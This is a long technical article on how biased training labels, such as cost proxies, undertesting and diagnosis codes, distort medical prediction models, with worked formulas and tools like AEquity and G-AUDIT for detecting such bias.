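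The team then trained three new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. The labels were total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None of the models used race. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%. The middle columns give these patients' share of all costs and illness among the patients held out for testing.

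| Training label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but had much less effect on the models' ability to find expensive or sick people. The model trained on chronic conditions captured 4.4 percentage points less of total costs than the one trained on total costs, but only half a point less of avoidable costs, which a care programme has the best chance of preventing.

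Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have made the group 18.3% Black, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9% Black.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was to be expected because the new label included health, which the test measured. The re-test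 covered only predictions. The article reports a plan to put better labels into a future version of the product, but it does not report any change in who received help.

Obermeyer returned to the subject in KFF's June 2026 podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, which discusses how far the industry has come since the study. KFF's summary emphasises that AI can analyse data very precisely, but context determines whether the result is useful and fair. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026), a November article for hospital leaders, says that US health care is adopting AI faster than it is building the governance needed to detect inequity, while federal requirements are narrowing.

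Other records of health care use raise the same problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) examines four common models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Readmission depends on insurance, local hospitals and willingness to seek help as well as on illness. It could understate or overstate how sick a group is, because poor access can keep a sick patient from returning and poor follow-up care can cause a return that better care would have prevented. Black, Hispanic and poorer patients in the United States have higher readmission rates than average, but those rates don't show which effect is stronger. Wang and colleagues found no validation study of any of the four models that compared performance between Black and white patients.

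### Missing diagnoses

To label patients for a disease model, researchers often search medical records for a positive test or a diagnosis code. They usually count everyone else as healthy, including people who were never tested. They include untested people because a model trained only on tested patients might work only for the small fraction of people who get tested.

Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people each contain 100 people with a disease, so the true prevalence is 10% in both. Doctors test 80 of the sick people in group A and 50 in group B, and the test is perfect. The records then show a prevalence of 8% in group A and 5% in group B. A model that can recognise the group will learn that the disease is 1.6 times as common in group A. All the label errors are among the negatives, which include 20 sick people in group A and 50 in group B.

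More generally, with a test that never gives a false positive,

P(recorded as sick | X) = P(sick | X) · P(tested | sick, X)

The error here is proportional to the true risk, so it is largest for the people at highest risk. If the testing shares of 80% and 50% hold at every level of risk, a person with a true risk of 30% gets a prediction of 24% in group A and 15% in group B. With a cutoff of 20%, the model flags people in group A once their true risk reaches 25%, but people in group B only once it reaches 40%.

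If the model can't distinguish the groups, it predicts about 6.5% for both. The false difference between them disappears, but everyone's estimated risk is about a third too low.

Training only on tested patients may not solve the problem. If doctors also test 20% of the healthy people in each group, they test 80 sick and 180 healthy people in group A, and 31% of them test positive. In group B they test 50 sick and 180 healthy people, and 22% test positive. The false difference is smaller but still there, and it is hard to detect from the overall testing rates, which are 26% in group A and 23% in group B.

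A test that misses more cases in one group has the same effect as testing fewer people in that group. For example, the HbA1c test misses more cases of diabetes in people with G6PD deficiency. To account for this, the second factor in the formula becomes the probability that a sick person gets tested and the test detects the disease.

### When undertesting distorts a model

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, worked out when missing tests make a model perform worse for one group than for another. They use "disparate censorship" for any difference between groups in the overall testing rate, and "undertesting" for a lower testing rate among people with the same risk. Either can occur without the other. If one group is healthier, doctors may reasonably test fewer of its members. Overall rates can also be equal while doctors test too few of one group's high-risk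 people and more of its low-risk people.

Their two measures of ranking are the gap in AUC between groups and the gap in cross-AUC. Cross-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick person in one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person in the other. If this probability depends on which group the sick person comes from, the model favours one group when patients compete for the same places.

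If the groups have the same distribution of inputs and the same risk at each input value, undertesting produces no gap. The inputs don't distinguish the groups, so the wrong labels affect both equally, as in the 6.5% case above.

When one group has higher risk overall because its inputs are distributed differently, the effect of undertesting depends on which group doctors undertest. Chang and colleagues simulated patients with ten characteristics and raised the level of risk at which doctors tested one group. When doctors undertested the high-risk group, the AUC gap and the cross-AUC gap both grew as more cases went unrecorded. When they undertested the low-risk group, the AUC gap never exceeded 0.01 and the cross-AUC gap stayed between 0.04 and 0.06, even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases. The high-risk group contains most of the sick people, so leaving its members untested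 removes far more correct positive labels.

A gap can also arise if the same symptoms indicate different risks in different groups. Heart attacks, for example, can cause different symptoms in women and men. If doctors decide whom to test based on the symptoms typical of men, they will miss women whose symptoms differ, and the model will learn that those symptoms are harmless. The gap vanishes only if doctors rank patients within each group in order of true risk, which is a restrictive condition. They can meet it even if they set the bar for testing too high.

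These results come from simulations and proofs in which the inputs perfectly determine who is sick, and real data are messier. Even with no gap in ranking, a model can underestimate risk for every member of an undertested group, which matters when a doctor compares the score with a fixed threshold.

Chang and colleagues compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of Boston hospital records that many researchers use to train models. It contained 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Doctors ordered several tests significantly less often for Black patients, including blood counts, blood cultures, chest X-rays and arterial blood gases. The difference in blood cultures could directly affect sepsis labels, because some definitions of sepsis require a culture order. The researchers acknowledge that lower rates do not prove undertesting, since the two groups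 may have come to hospital with different illnesses.

The error can also sustain itself. If a model gives members of an undertested group low scores and doctors use those scores to decide whom to test, they will test even fewer people in that group. The next version of the model then trains on records that miss even more of the group's cases.

### Models trained on diagnosis codes

Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and insurers in the United States use these codes to decide how much to pay. A code therefore reflects billing practice as well as illness. In KFF's *AI: Show Me the Outcomes* (2026), Toyin Ajayi, who runs the health care company Cityblock Health, says that roughly 60% of investment in health care AI goes to billing, coding and risk adjustment. If some hospitals use such tools to find more billable diagnoses, their patients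 may look sicker in their records than equally sick patients elsewhere, and the difference could correlate with patients' insurance status or income.

A recent study shows how hard it is to tell what a model has learned from codes. In *Associations Between Echocardiographic Traits and AI–ECG Predictions of Heart Failure*, Stenhede, Orstad and colleagues (2026) examined a model that estimates the risk of heart failure from an electrocardiogram. Its developers had trained it on ICD codes combined with NT-proBNP, a blood marker that also rises with age and weak kidneys. The researchers compared the model's scores with heart ultrasound measurements, which were not used in training, for 8,147 patients at a Norwegian hospital.

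The model had learned a good deal about the heart, as its scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with an ultrasound measure of how well the main pumping chamber contracts lengthwise. (A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same people; 1 means they match exactly and 0 means no relation.) But the scores' relation to heart measurements differed between men and women, although sex was neither an input nor the label. The correlation with ejection fraction, the share of blood that the chamber pumps out with each beat, was −0.49 in men and −0.39 in women. The correlation with the thickness of the wall between the two lower chambers was 0.11 in men and 0.34 in women.

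Stenhede and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have learned real physiology, since heart failure with a normal ejection fraction is known to differ between the sexes. But the diagnostic labels were imperfect, so the scores might instead reflect biases in how doctors had diagnosed patients. The ultrasound comparison cannot show which explanation is correct.

The same uncertainty applies to race. Among 36,286 patients at a New York hospital, the model generally gave Black men higher scores than other patients with similar ultrasound measurements. Heart failure may be more common among Black men, but the researchers could not check because that dataset contained no diagnoses. Underdiagnosis of Black patients in the training data would tend to lower their scores, so it does not obviously explain this result.

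The Norwegian records also show how much a diagnostic label depends on its date. Only 735 of the 8,147 patients had a heart failure code before their electrocardiogram, but 2,293 had one by the time the researchers extracted the data. Using only the earlier codes, the other 1,558 would have been labeled healthy. Some of them may have developed the disease later, but others probably already had it and were diagnosed because of the hospital visit. If one group waits longer for a diagnosis, an early cut-off date will mislabel more of its members.

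### Bias depends on the purpose

One reply to the cost study is that cost was the right label. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside for next year should train its model on cost, and the model should predict lower spending for patients whose care will cost less. Adding $1,801 to each Black patient's forecast would make the budget less accurate.

Obermeyer and colleagues accept part of this argument. They call the manufacturer's choice reasonable because the programme aimed partly to reduce costs, and the patients with the highest future costs might benefit most from it. In the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer says that using algorithms to direct help to people who need it is good, and that the problem is that many of the algorithms are biased.

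Their main answer draws on evidence that care programmes mostly prevent sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays. The same evidence indicates that spending on primary care and help at home goes up, and that total costs do not fall. Even a manager who cared only about money would therefore have reason to prefer avoidable costs as the label. In the experiment, training on that label captured more of the avoidable costs than training on total cost did, and it also selected more Black patients.

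The two sides disagree about the target condition D, and the size of the offset δ depends on that choice, even with the same data. If the target is next year's spending, δ is zero because the label and the target are the same. For Black patients, δ is −$1,801 if the target is the number of chronic conditions and −$1,144 if it is the particular set of conditions a patient has. Whether a label is biased therefore depends on its stated purpose, and a reviewer who does not know the purpose cannot say whether a difference between groups is an error.

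The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy if the goal is to find the patients the programme would help most. Someone with a single badly managed condition may gain much more from extra appointments than a very sick patient would. Measuring that benefit would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

Whether recorded diagnoses are a suitable measure also depends on the purpose. In the example with two groups, a clinic can use the recorded rates of 8% and 5% to estimate how many diagnosed patients it will have to treat, provided testing habits stay the same. Those rates are unsuitable for deciding whom to screen, because screening is meant to find the people whom doctors have missed.

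Reusing a model for a new purpose can also cause problems. A cost forecast can be accurate and harmless in a finance department, but if the hospital later uses the same scores to assign nurses, the offset affects who gets care. Similarly, a payment formula based on predicted cost gives less money to clinics whose patients have received too little care in the past. Those clinics may then spend less, which makes the original forecast look correct.

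## Testing the label before training

Tracing shows where group information could enter a label, but not how much of it does. Several checks can estimate the amount before training. The most reliable one needs a reference measurement of the target condition for some of the people. The others need less, but their results have more possible explanations.

### Comparing labels at equal reference values

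When some people have both the label and a reference measurement, a reviewer can ask whether people with the same reference value get the same label in each group. For a numerical label, this means fitting the regression

L = a + bD + cA

Here D is the reference value and A is the group, coded 0 or 1. The coefficient b is the rise in the label for each unit of D, and a is the average label in group 0 when D is zero. The coefficient c is the average label in group 1 minus the average label in group 0, among people with the same D. If D is accurate, c estimates the offset δ.

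Statisticians call this method analysis of covariance. The tutorial *The Ancova model for comparing two groups* lists its assumptions, including that the slope b is the same in both groups. Under these assumptions, c equals the difference in average labels minus b times the difference in average reference values, so it can be far from zero even when the groups have identical average labels. *A cautionary note on the use of the Analysis of Covariance (ANCOVA)* simulates such a case. Native and non-native speakers both average 50 on a listening test, but native speakers average 25 on a reading test and non-native speakers average 17. With reading as D and listening as L, non-native speakers score 8b points higher on the listening test than native speakers who read equally well.

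HbA1c, the blood test for diabetes, shows why adjusting for D matters. *HbA1c Performance in African Descent Populations in the United States* lists a study of people whose glucose tolerance tests showed no diabetes. HbA1c was 0.19 percentage points higher in African American than in white participants (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.24). People without diabetes can still differ in blood sugar, so excluding diabetes does not make D equal. But *Effect of ethnicity on HbA1c levels in individuals without diabetes* describes a cohort of 1,100 African American and 1,445 white people in which a difference of similar size remained after researchers adjusted for fasting glucose and glucose two hours after a sugary drink.

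A single c can mislead if the slopes differ between groups. *Ethnicity modifies the relation between fasting plasma glucose and HbA1c* found that, in Singapore, Malays and Indians had lower HbA1c than Chinese people at low fasting glucose and higher HbA1c at high fasting glucose. The lines crossed at about 5 mmol/l. At 7.0 mmol/l, the threshold for diabetes, the gap was 0.19 to 0.24 percentage points. A regression with parallel lines would average the negative and positive gaps, so c could be near zero in a mostly healthy sample. Yet a single HbA1c cut-off would classify more Malays and Indians as diabetic than a glucose cut-off would. Adding a term dDA to the regression lets the slopes differ. The gap at any reference value is then c + dD, and the reviewer should report it at the cut-off that doctors will use.

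Checking the label takes fewer people than training does, but often more than a hospital has available. In the Veterans hospitals, oximeter readings had a random error of about 7 percentage points and an offset of 1.7 points between Black and white patients. Estimating that offset to within half a point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500 patients per group.

### Errors in the reference measurement

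Random error in the label averages out of c, but random error in D does not. Suppose that the recorded reference value is D plus an error that is unrelated to the group. Let λ be the reliability of the reference, meaning the share of its variance within each group that comes from real differences between people. The error flattens the fitted slope from b to λb. The regression then subtracts too little of the real difference between the groups, and the remainder ends up in the group coefficient:

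estimated c = c + (1 − λ)bΔ

Δ is the real difference in average D between group 1 and group 0. If the groups have the same average, the error does not bias the estimated offset. If b is 1, λ is 0.8 and group 1 is sicker by one standard deviation, a fair label appears to have an offset of 0.2 towards higher values for group 1, and a label with a true offset of −0.2 appears fair.

Earlier comparisons of HbA1c by race may have relied on too little glucose data. *Disparities in Glycemic Outcomes Persist in Youth with Type 1 Diabetes* notes that studies finding higher HbA1c in Black patients at similar average glucose used fingerstick tests or 14 days of continuous monitoring. HbA1c reflects roughly three months of blood sugar. If the Black patients had higher blood sugar over those months, part of the reported gap came from the short monitoring period.

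In the cost data, Black patients had more chronic conditions on average, so random error in the count of conditions would make their $1,801 shortfall in spending look smaller than it was.

*Analyzing average and conditional effects with multigroup multilevel structural equation models* says the distortion from unreliable covariates is well known, and recommends models that estimate the error from several measurements of the same covariate. A simpler version is to measure some people twice. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the two readings within each group estimates λ, which the reviewer can use to subtract the false part of c.

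Repeated measurement does not help if the reference itself is biased between groups. If it reads γ too high in group 1, the estimated c falls by bγ, regardless of the number of participants.

Who gets the reference test can also distort the comparison. If doctors order it more often for one group, or for sicker people, the regression can still recover c because it compares people with equal D. Ordering the test based on the label is more harmful. Suppose a clinic measures kidney filtration directly only in patients whose estimated filtration is below 60, and the estimate is too high in group 1. At a true value of 58, members of group 1 get the direct test only if random error has pulled their estimate down, so the offset looks smaller in the clinic's data than it is. Testing a random sample of patients avoids this.

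Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, applied the same idea to labels that are outlines instead of numbers. Their dataset covers 1,506 breast cancer patients, and each MRI scan has one tumour outline from an automated program and one from expert radiologists. They treated the experts' outlines as the reference and measured how well the automated ones overlapped them with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Automated outlines for women aged 40 or under reached a high-quality score about 70% as often as those for women aged 55 or over. But age accounted for only about 1% of the variation in quality.

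Even this weak relationship affected later results. The team trained a model on the experts' outlines, with equal numbers of women from three age groups, and found a gap of 0.040 in average Dice score between the best- and worst-served groups. When they tested the same model against the automated outlines, the gap was 0.056, or 40% larger. Checking predictions against the biased label therefore exaggerated the problem, although it had hidden the one in the cost study. Training on the automated outlines widened the gap to 0.066, measured against the experts' outlines. The gap of 0.040 needs another explanation. Younger women's tumours were larger and more varied, and dense breast tissue may have made the experts' own outlines less accurate for them.

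### Comparing candidate labels and later outcomes

Without a reference measurement, a reviewer can group people by label value and compare something else about them, such as another candidate label or their health a year later. *Can HbA1c Alone Be Safely Used to Guide Insulin Therapy* makes this kind of comparison. Among young people with type 1 diabetes whose HbA1c was above 7%, average glucose from continuous monitors was considerably lower in East African patients than in mostly American reference populations with the same HbA1c. The usual formula for converting HbA1c to average glucose would therefore overestimate these patients' blood sugar, though the data could not show why the groups differed.

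A difference at equal label values does not prove label bias, because random error in a fair label can produce one. Suppose that group 1 is sicker on average. A high label in group 0 is then more likely to be a lucky or unlucky error, while a high label in group 1 is more likely to reflect real illness. If D and the error are normally distributed and the label has reliability ρ, the difference in average D at equal label values is

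(1 − ρ)Δ − ρδ

With Δ = 1, ρ = 0.8 and no offset at all, group 1 is sicker by 0.2 at every value of the label.

Random error makes a label look too low for the sicker group when groups are compared at equal label values, but too high when they are compared at equal reference values. Running both comparisons helps to rule out random error. In the cost study, Black patients were sicker on average, so random error could explain some of their extra illness at equal risk scores. It cannot explain their lower costs at equal numbers of conditions, because it would have made their costs look higher in that comparison.

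Two candidate labels on the same scale allow a more exact comparison. If L₁ = D + δ₁A + ε₁ and L₂ = D + δ₂A + ε₂, subtracting one from the other removes D, so the average of L₁ − L₂ differs between the groups by δ₁ − δ₂. For example, kidney filtration can be estimated from both creatinine and cystatin C. If the creatinine estimate minus the cystatin estimate is on average 4 units lower in group 1 than in group 0, at least one of the estimates has an offset. The creatinine and cystatin offsets could be −4 and 0, 0 and 4, or −10 and −6. A third label would add another difference between offsets but would not determine the size of any one offset.

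Agreement between two labels is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both may be biased in the same way. For example, medical costs and diagnosis codes both understate illness in a group with poor access to care. Agreement is more informative when the labels have different sources of error, as with a billing record and a blood test from a home-visit survey. Disagreement is ambiguous if the labels measure different things. Total cost and number of chronic conditions might disagree because one is biased, or because one group's conditions are cheaper to treat.

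Later outcomes such as kidney failure or death depend less on doctors' habits of testing and coding, but they do depend on treatment. If one group receives worse care after the label is recorded, its members will have worse outcomes than other patients with the same label value, even if the label was fair. If doctors treat everyone with a high label value well, outcomes may look equally good across groups even though one group was sicker to begin with.

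### Learning curves: AEquity

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, propose a way to choose among candidate labels with a small sample and no reference measurement. Their method, AEquity, tests whether the people to whom a label assigns high risk are about equally hard to learn from in each group. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The procedure for choosing a label is as follows:

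1. Draw a small sample with equal numbers from each group.
2. Use one candidate label to divide the sample into high-risk and low-risk people.
3. Within each risk category, train the autoencoder on each group separately, using more and more people, and record the reconstruction error at each sample size.
4. Fit a curve to the error and use its second derivative, which measures how quickly the curve is flattening, to estimate the sample size the group needs. The AEq score is the base-2 logarithm of that number.
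5. Repeat the process for the other candidate labels and choose the one with the smallest difference in AEq between groups.

A higher AEq means a group's data are more varied or complicated, so the network needs more examples. Gulamali and colleagues repeat the calculation on 50 resampled datasets to get confidence intervals.

They tested AEquity on health insurance data with the three labels from the cost study, using 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white. When total cost defined high risk, the AEq scores of Black and white patients differed by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). Because the scale is base-2, one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. The difference was also significant when avoidable cost was the label, but not when active chronic conditions were (interval −0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, the groups differed significantly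 on all three labels, though least on chronic conditions.

AEquity picked the label that the original researchers had preferred, using about 3% of the data. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case in which the preferred label was already known.

The main objection is that a label can be invalid even when the data it selects are similar across groups. A label assigned by coin toss would select a random sample from each group, so if the groups were equally varied overall, the AEq difference would be near zero even though the label measured nothing. The AEq score is also a single number for how hard the data are to learn, so two groups with different illnesses can have equal scores. A correct label can also fail the test. If a disease takes more varied forms in women than in men, the women with the disease should have a higher AEq, and choosing the label with the smallest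 difference could discard an accurate diagnosis.

Gulamali and colleagues also used AEquity to choose between periods of follow-up for predicting death in a US health survey. The difference between Black and white participants was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five, so they chose five years. But these are different target conditions, and a doctor who needs to know who may die this year cannot use the five-year label instead. The five-year difference was also still well above zero.

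Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot identify the cause of a difference and that someone still has to obtain better labels when it finds a distorted one. They did not examine label bias in their chest X-ray experiments because they had no gold-standard labels. AEquity is most useful for deciding which labels to check first when reference measurements are expensive.

### Auditing the dataset: G-AUDIT

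Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed a tool that searches a dataset for possible shortcuts before training. *Data AUDIT* (2023) described an image-only version. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended it to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. In July 2026, ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reported its publication in npj Digital Medicine.

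The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives an example of a problem the tool is meant to detect. Cancer clinics often photograph skin lesions next to a ruler to track their growth, while general clinics do not. A model trained on images from both can learn to treat rulers as a sign of cancer.

G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as age, sex, clinic or camera, two scores. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y,

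MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label, and computing it requires no training. Detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the inputs. The tool trains a model to predict the attribute, tests it on people left out of training, and computes the mutual information between the predictions and the true values. Both scores include a correction for chance.

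Detectability can mislead because a network may infer the attribute from the disease itself. If older people have more cancers, a network that recognises cancer can guess age from it. When the disease produces the features in the image, Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate attribute models for patients with each label. They don't separate patients by label when the inputs lead to the label, as vital signs come before death in intensive care, because separating them can create associations that don't otherwise exist. For example, if trauma and infection are unrelated but both cause deaths, then among patients who died, those without trauma are more likely to have had an infection.

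The researchers applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 skin images with lesions labeled malignant or benign, leaving out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
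| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original image size scored highest on both measures, even though the researchers had resized every image before the test. These attributes probably indicate the clinic or the camera. A network can still predict a trait that has low detectability. The network that produced a detectability of 0.168 for sex predicted sex with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.74.

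Annotators labelled 5,201 passages from medical records for stigmatising language. In two of three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But specialty can also indicate sex or race, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive care records for 34,386 patients, many of the most detectable attributes were indicators that a test result was missing.

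To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added an artificial marker to the inputs. They made it as strongly associated with the label as a real attribute was, then reversed the association at test time. AUC fell by about 0.2 when the marker matched the most useful attributes. This is a worst case, since the marker was perfectly visible and real associations rarely reverse completely.

G-AUDIT reveals less about label bias than comparing the label with a reference does. In the additive model, detectability indicates how closely P(A = 1 | X) can follow the true group, and so how much of an offset could pass into the predictions. Utility reflects the total difference between groups in the label, Δ + δ. High utility may come from a real difference in disease, so, as Drenkow and colleagues say, experts must decide whether an attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate cause. Utility near zero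 does not rule out label bias, because a real difference and an offset may cancel. If people with darker skin had more malignant lesions in this dataset but doctors missed more of them, the utility of skin colour could still be 0.000.

### What identifies label bias

Mhasawade and colleagues work out which conclusions about the target condition follow from a proxy. They ask whether people with the same model score have the same average outcome across groups, a property they call sufficiency. The answer depends on whether the condition causes the proxy or the reverse, and on whether the proxy is unbiased.

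| Proxy | What always follows | What follows only with further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, caused by the condition | A gap on the proxy means a gap on the condition | No gap on the proxy means no gap on the condition |
| Unbiased, a cause of the condition | No gap on the proxy means no gap on the condition | A gap on the proxy means a gap on the condition |
| Biased | Nothing | No gap on the proxy means a gap on the condition |

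The further assumptions extend faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects do not happen to cancel out. The proxy must also be informative enough for a gap in the condition to show up in it. In a simulation of 10,000 people, Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model on a biased proxy. The model had no gap on that proxy but had one on the true outcome and on two unbiased proxies. The gap was smaller on the noisier unbiased proxy, so a small study using a noisy proxy could easily miss it.

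The proxy data alone cannot show which row of the table applies, because a real difference between the groups looks the same in that data as an offset. Testing directly whether the proxy is unbiased requires data on the condition itself.

A reviewer needs to know the causal order and have at least one other measure that is unbiased to tell a real difference from an offset. The reviewer has to assume that this measure is unbiased, based on knowledge of how the measurement works. Mhasawade and colleagues assumed in their analysis of the cost data that the number of chronic conditions was an unbiased proxy for health. That assumption fails if doctors miss more illness in Black patients. The researchers leave open whether anyone can identify a biased proxy when no unbiased one is available.

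The risk is greatest when every available measure is biased. In another of their simulations, both proxies were biased, and a model trained on the true outcome showed gaps between groups on both. A reviewer who had only those two proxies would have rejected the correct model.

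## Comparing the model with age, sex and race alone

Checks on a label cannot show what a particular model has learned from it. Once the model exists, the cheapest test is to find out how much of its score a few demographic facts could have achieved. The test needs no reference measurement and no access to the model's internal workings, only its predictions, the labels, and each person's age, sex and, if recorded, race. It has three steps:

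1. Fit a demographics-only baseline, a simple model given nothing but those traits, to the same label. Score it on the same held-out people as the full model.
2. Score the full model, unchanged, separately inside each group, where knowing the group cannot help.
3. Retrain the full model inside each group and score it again.

The first two steps usually take minutes. The third takes about as long as the original training, but it can reveal evidence that the second misses. A model trained on everyone may learn to identify the group and little else, because that reduced its error the most, whereas one trained on a single group can score well only by finding other evidence.

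### Testosterone from retinal photographs

In the clearest early case, Gerrits and colleagues trained a network to predict testosterone from photographs, and it mostly learned to tell men from women. They had 12,000 photographs, four from each participant. They trained on 60% of the people, used another 20% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 600, averaging the network's outputs over each person's four photographs. They trained similar networks for age, sex, blood pressure, HbA1c, body fat, cholesterol and several other measurements.

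The baseline, a linear regression on age and sex, predicted testosterone and relative fat mass (an estimate of body fat) better than the network did, but it was worse at predicting blood pressure and HbA1c.

They then scored the networks in subgroups. On a plot of predicted against measured testosterone, the points fell into two clusters, one for each sex. Scoring by age alone would not have shown this, because each of the four age bands contained both sexes, which kept R² for testosterone between 0.45 and 0.61 in every band. A reviewer therefore has to split the data by every trait that improves the baseline's predictions.

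For the third step, the team trained new networks on women only and on men only. These training sets are smaller, so the team also trained on a random half of the mixed data for comparison. The table gives R² on held-out people.

| Label | All training data | Random half | Women only | Men only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testosterone | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Relative fat mass | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
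| Systolic blood pressure | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| HbA1c | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Age | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Halving the data lowered R² for testosterone only to 0.48, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the scores of 0.03 and 0.04. The networks that predicted age worked as well when trained on one sex as on both, so single-sex training does not explain the low scores either.

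The networks could still predict blood pressure and HbA1c to some extent within each sex. Part of this may come from age, because both tend to rise with age and a network can estimate age from these photographs to within about three years. Gerrits and colleagues considered it infeasible to retrain the networks within age bands, but they scored the original networks in each band. For systolic blood pressure, R² was 0.23 to 0.30 in the three younger bands and 0.04 in people over 50. For HbA1c, it was 0.28 and 0.24 in the two middle bands, 0.06 in people over 50, and −0.14 in people under 30, which is worse than predicting the same value for everyone. These figures are rough because each band had only 130 to 163 people. The photographs probably contain some information about blood pressure and HbA1c beyond age and sex, but the networks did badly in people over 50, the group most likely to need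 treatment.

The result for relative fat mass shows that the first step can be too strict. The network performed worse than the regression, but a network trained only on women reached 0.23. The regression was given each person's exact age and sex, whereas the network had to infer them from the photographs. It is fairer to compare the baseline with a model given both the demographics and the photographs, because any improvement must then come from the photographs.

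The baseline should also predict as well as age and sex allow. A plain linear regression assumes that blood pressure rises by the same amount every year, and equally fast in both sexes. If that is wrong, a network can beat the regression just by learning a better curve for age. *Reliability and predictability of phenotype information from functional connectivity*, a study of predictions from brain scans, also included the square of age and the interactions between age and sex when removing demographic effects.

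That study and another found that sex accounted for most of the apparent success in predicting grip strength. Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022), in *Confounds in neuroimaging*, trained models on brain scans of 970 healthy young adults and tested them on 75 others. R² ranged from 0.108 to 0.536, depending on the type of scan, but only from −0.038 to 0.075 after correction for sex. Men have a stronger grip on average, and similar models identified sex from the scans with up to 93% accuracy. In the other study, the correlation for strength fell from 0.6 to 0.1 after adjustment for age and sex. Both studies used Human Connectome Project data, so neither independently confirms the other.

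### Why R² can fall without a shortcut

Labels usually vary less within a group than in the whole population. Because R² is measured relative to that variation, it can be lower within a group even if the model's errors are the same size and it has no information about the group.

A blood pressure cuff with a typical error of 8 mmHg at every age has an R² of 1 − 64/256 = 0.75 in a population where blood pressure has a standard deviation of 16 mmHg. In an age band where the standard deviation is 10 mmHg, its R² drops to 1 − 64/100 = 0.36, even though the cuff doesn't use age in its measurements.

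A paper can check this by reporting the error in the label's units next to the label's standard deviation in each group. The cuff's error stays at 8 mmHg, below the age band's standard deviation of 10 mmHg. A model that detected only the age band would predict the band's average for everyone, so its typical error would equal the standard deviation and its R² within the band would be zero.

The size of the expected fall follows from two numbers. Let B be the share of the label's variance that lies between groups, which is also the R² of a baseline that knows only the group. If the errors and variances are averaged over the groups in proportion to their size, then

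R² inside groups = (R² − B) / (1 − B)

For the cuff, B is 0.61 and the formula gives 0.36. The average R² within groups is positive only if the model beats the group-only baseline. A reader can estimate this average from a published overall R² and a baseline, even if nobody scored the groups separately.

This calculation helps interpret the R² of 0.04 for blood pressure in people over 50. In the whole study, the label had a standard deviation of 15.6 mmHg, and an R² of 0.40 corresponds to a typical error of about 12.1 mmHg. For the same error to give an R² of 0.04, the standard deviation among people over 50 would have to be about 12.3 mmHg. If it was larger, the network's errors were larger in that group too. The negative R² for HbA1c in people under 30 is easier to explain. Few of them have diabetes, so their HbA1c probably varies so little that even small errors exceed the variation.

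Reduced variation is a less convincing explanation for the testosterone result. Healthy men's levels range from roughly 10 to 30 nmol/L, yet the network trained on men accounted for only 4% of the variation. Women's levels are low and vary little in absolute terms, so measurement error might hide a weak signal in their data.

AUC has a similar weakness, although it doesn't depend on the label's variance. Sick and healthy people of the same age tend to be more alike than sick and healthy people in general, so they are harder to rank correctly.

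### Scoring against a second label

All three steps use the training label, so a model can pass them by learning errors in that label that vary within groups, such as the effect of muscle mass on creatinine. A fourth step is to score the model against a different label for the same condition.

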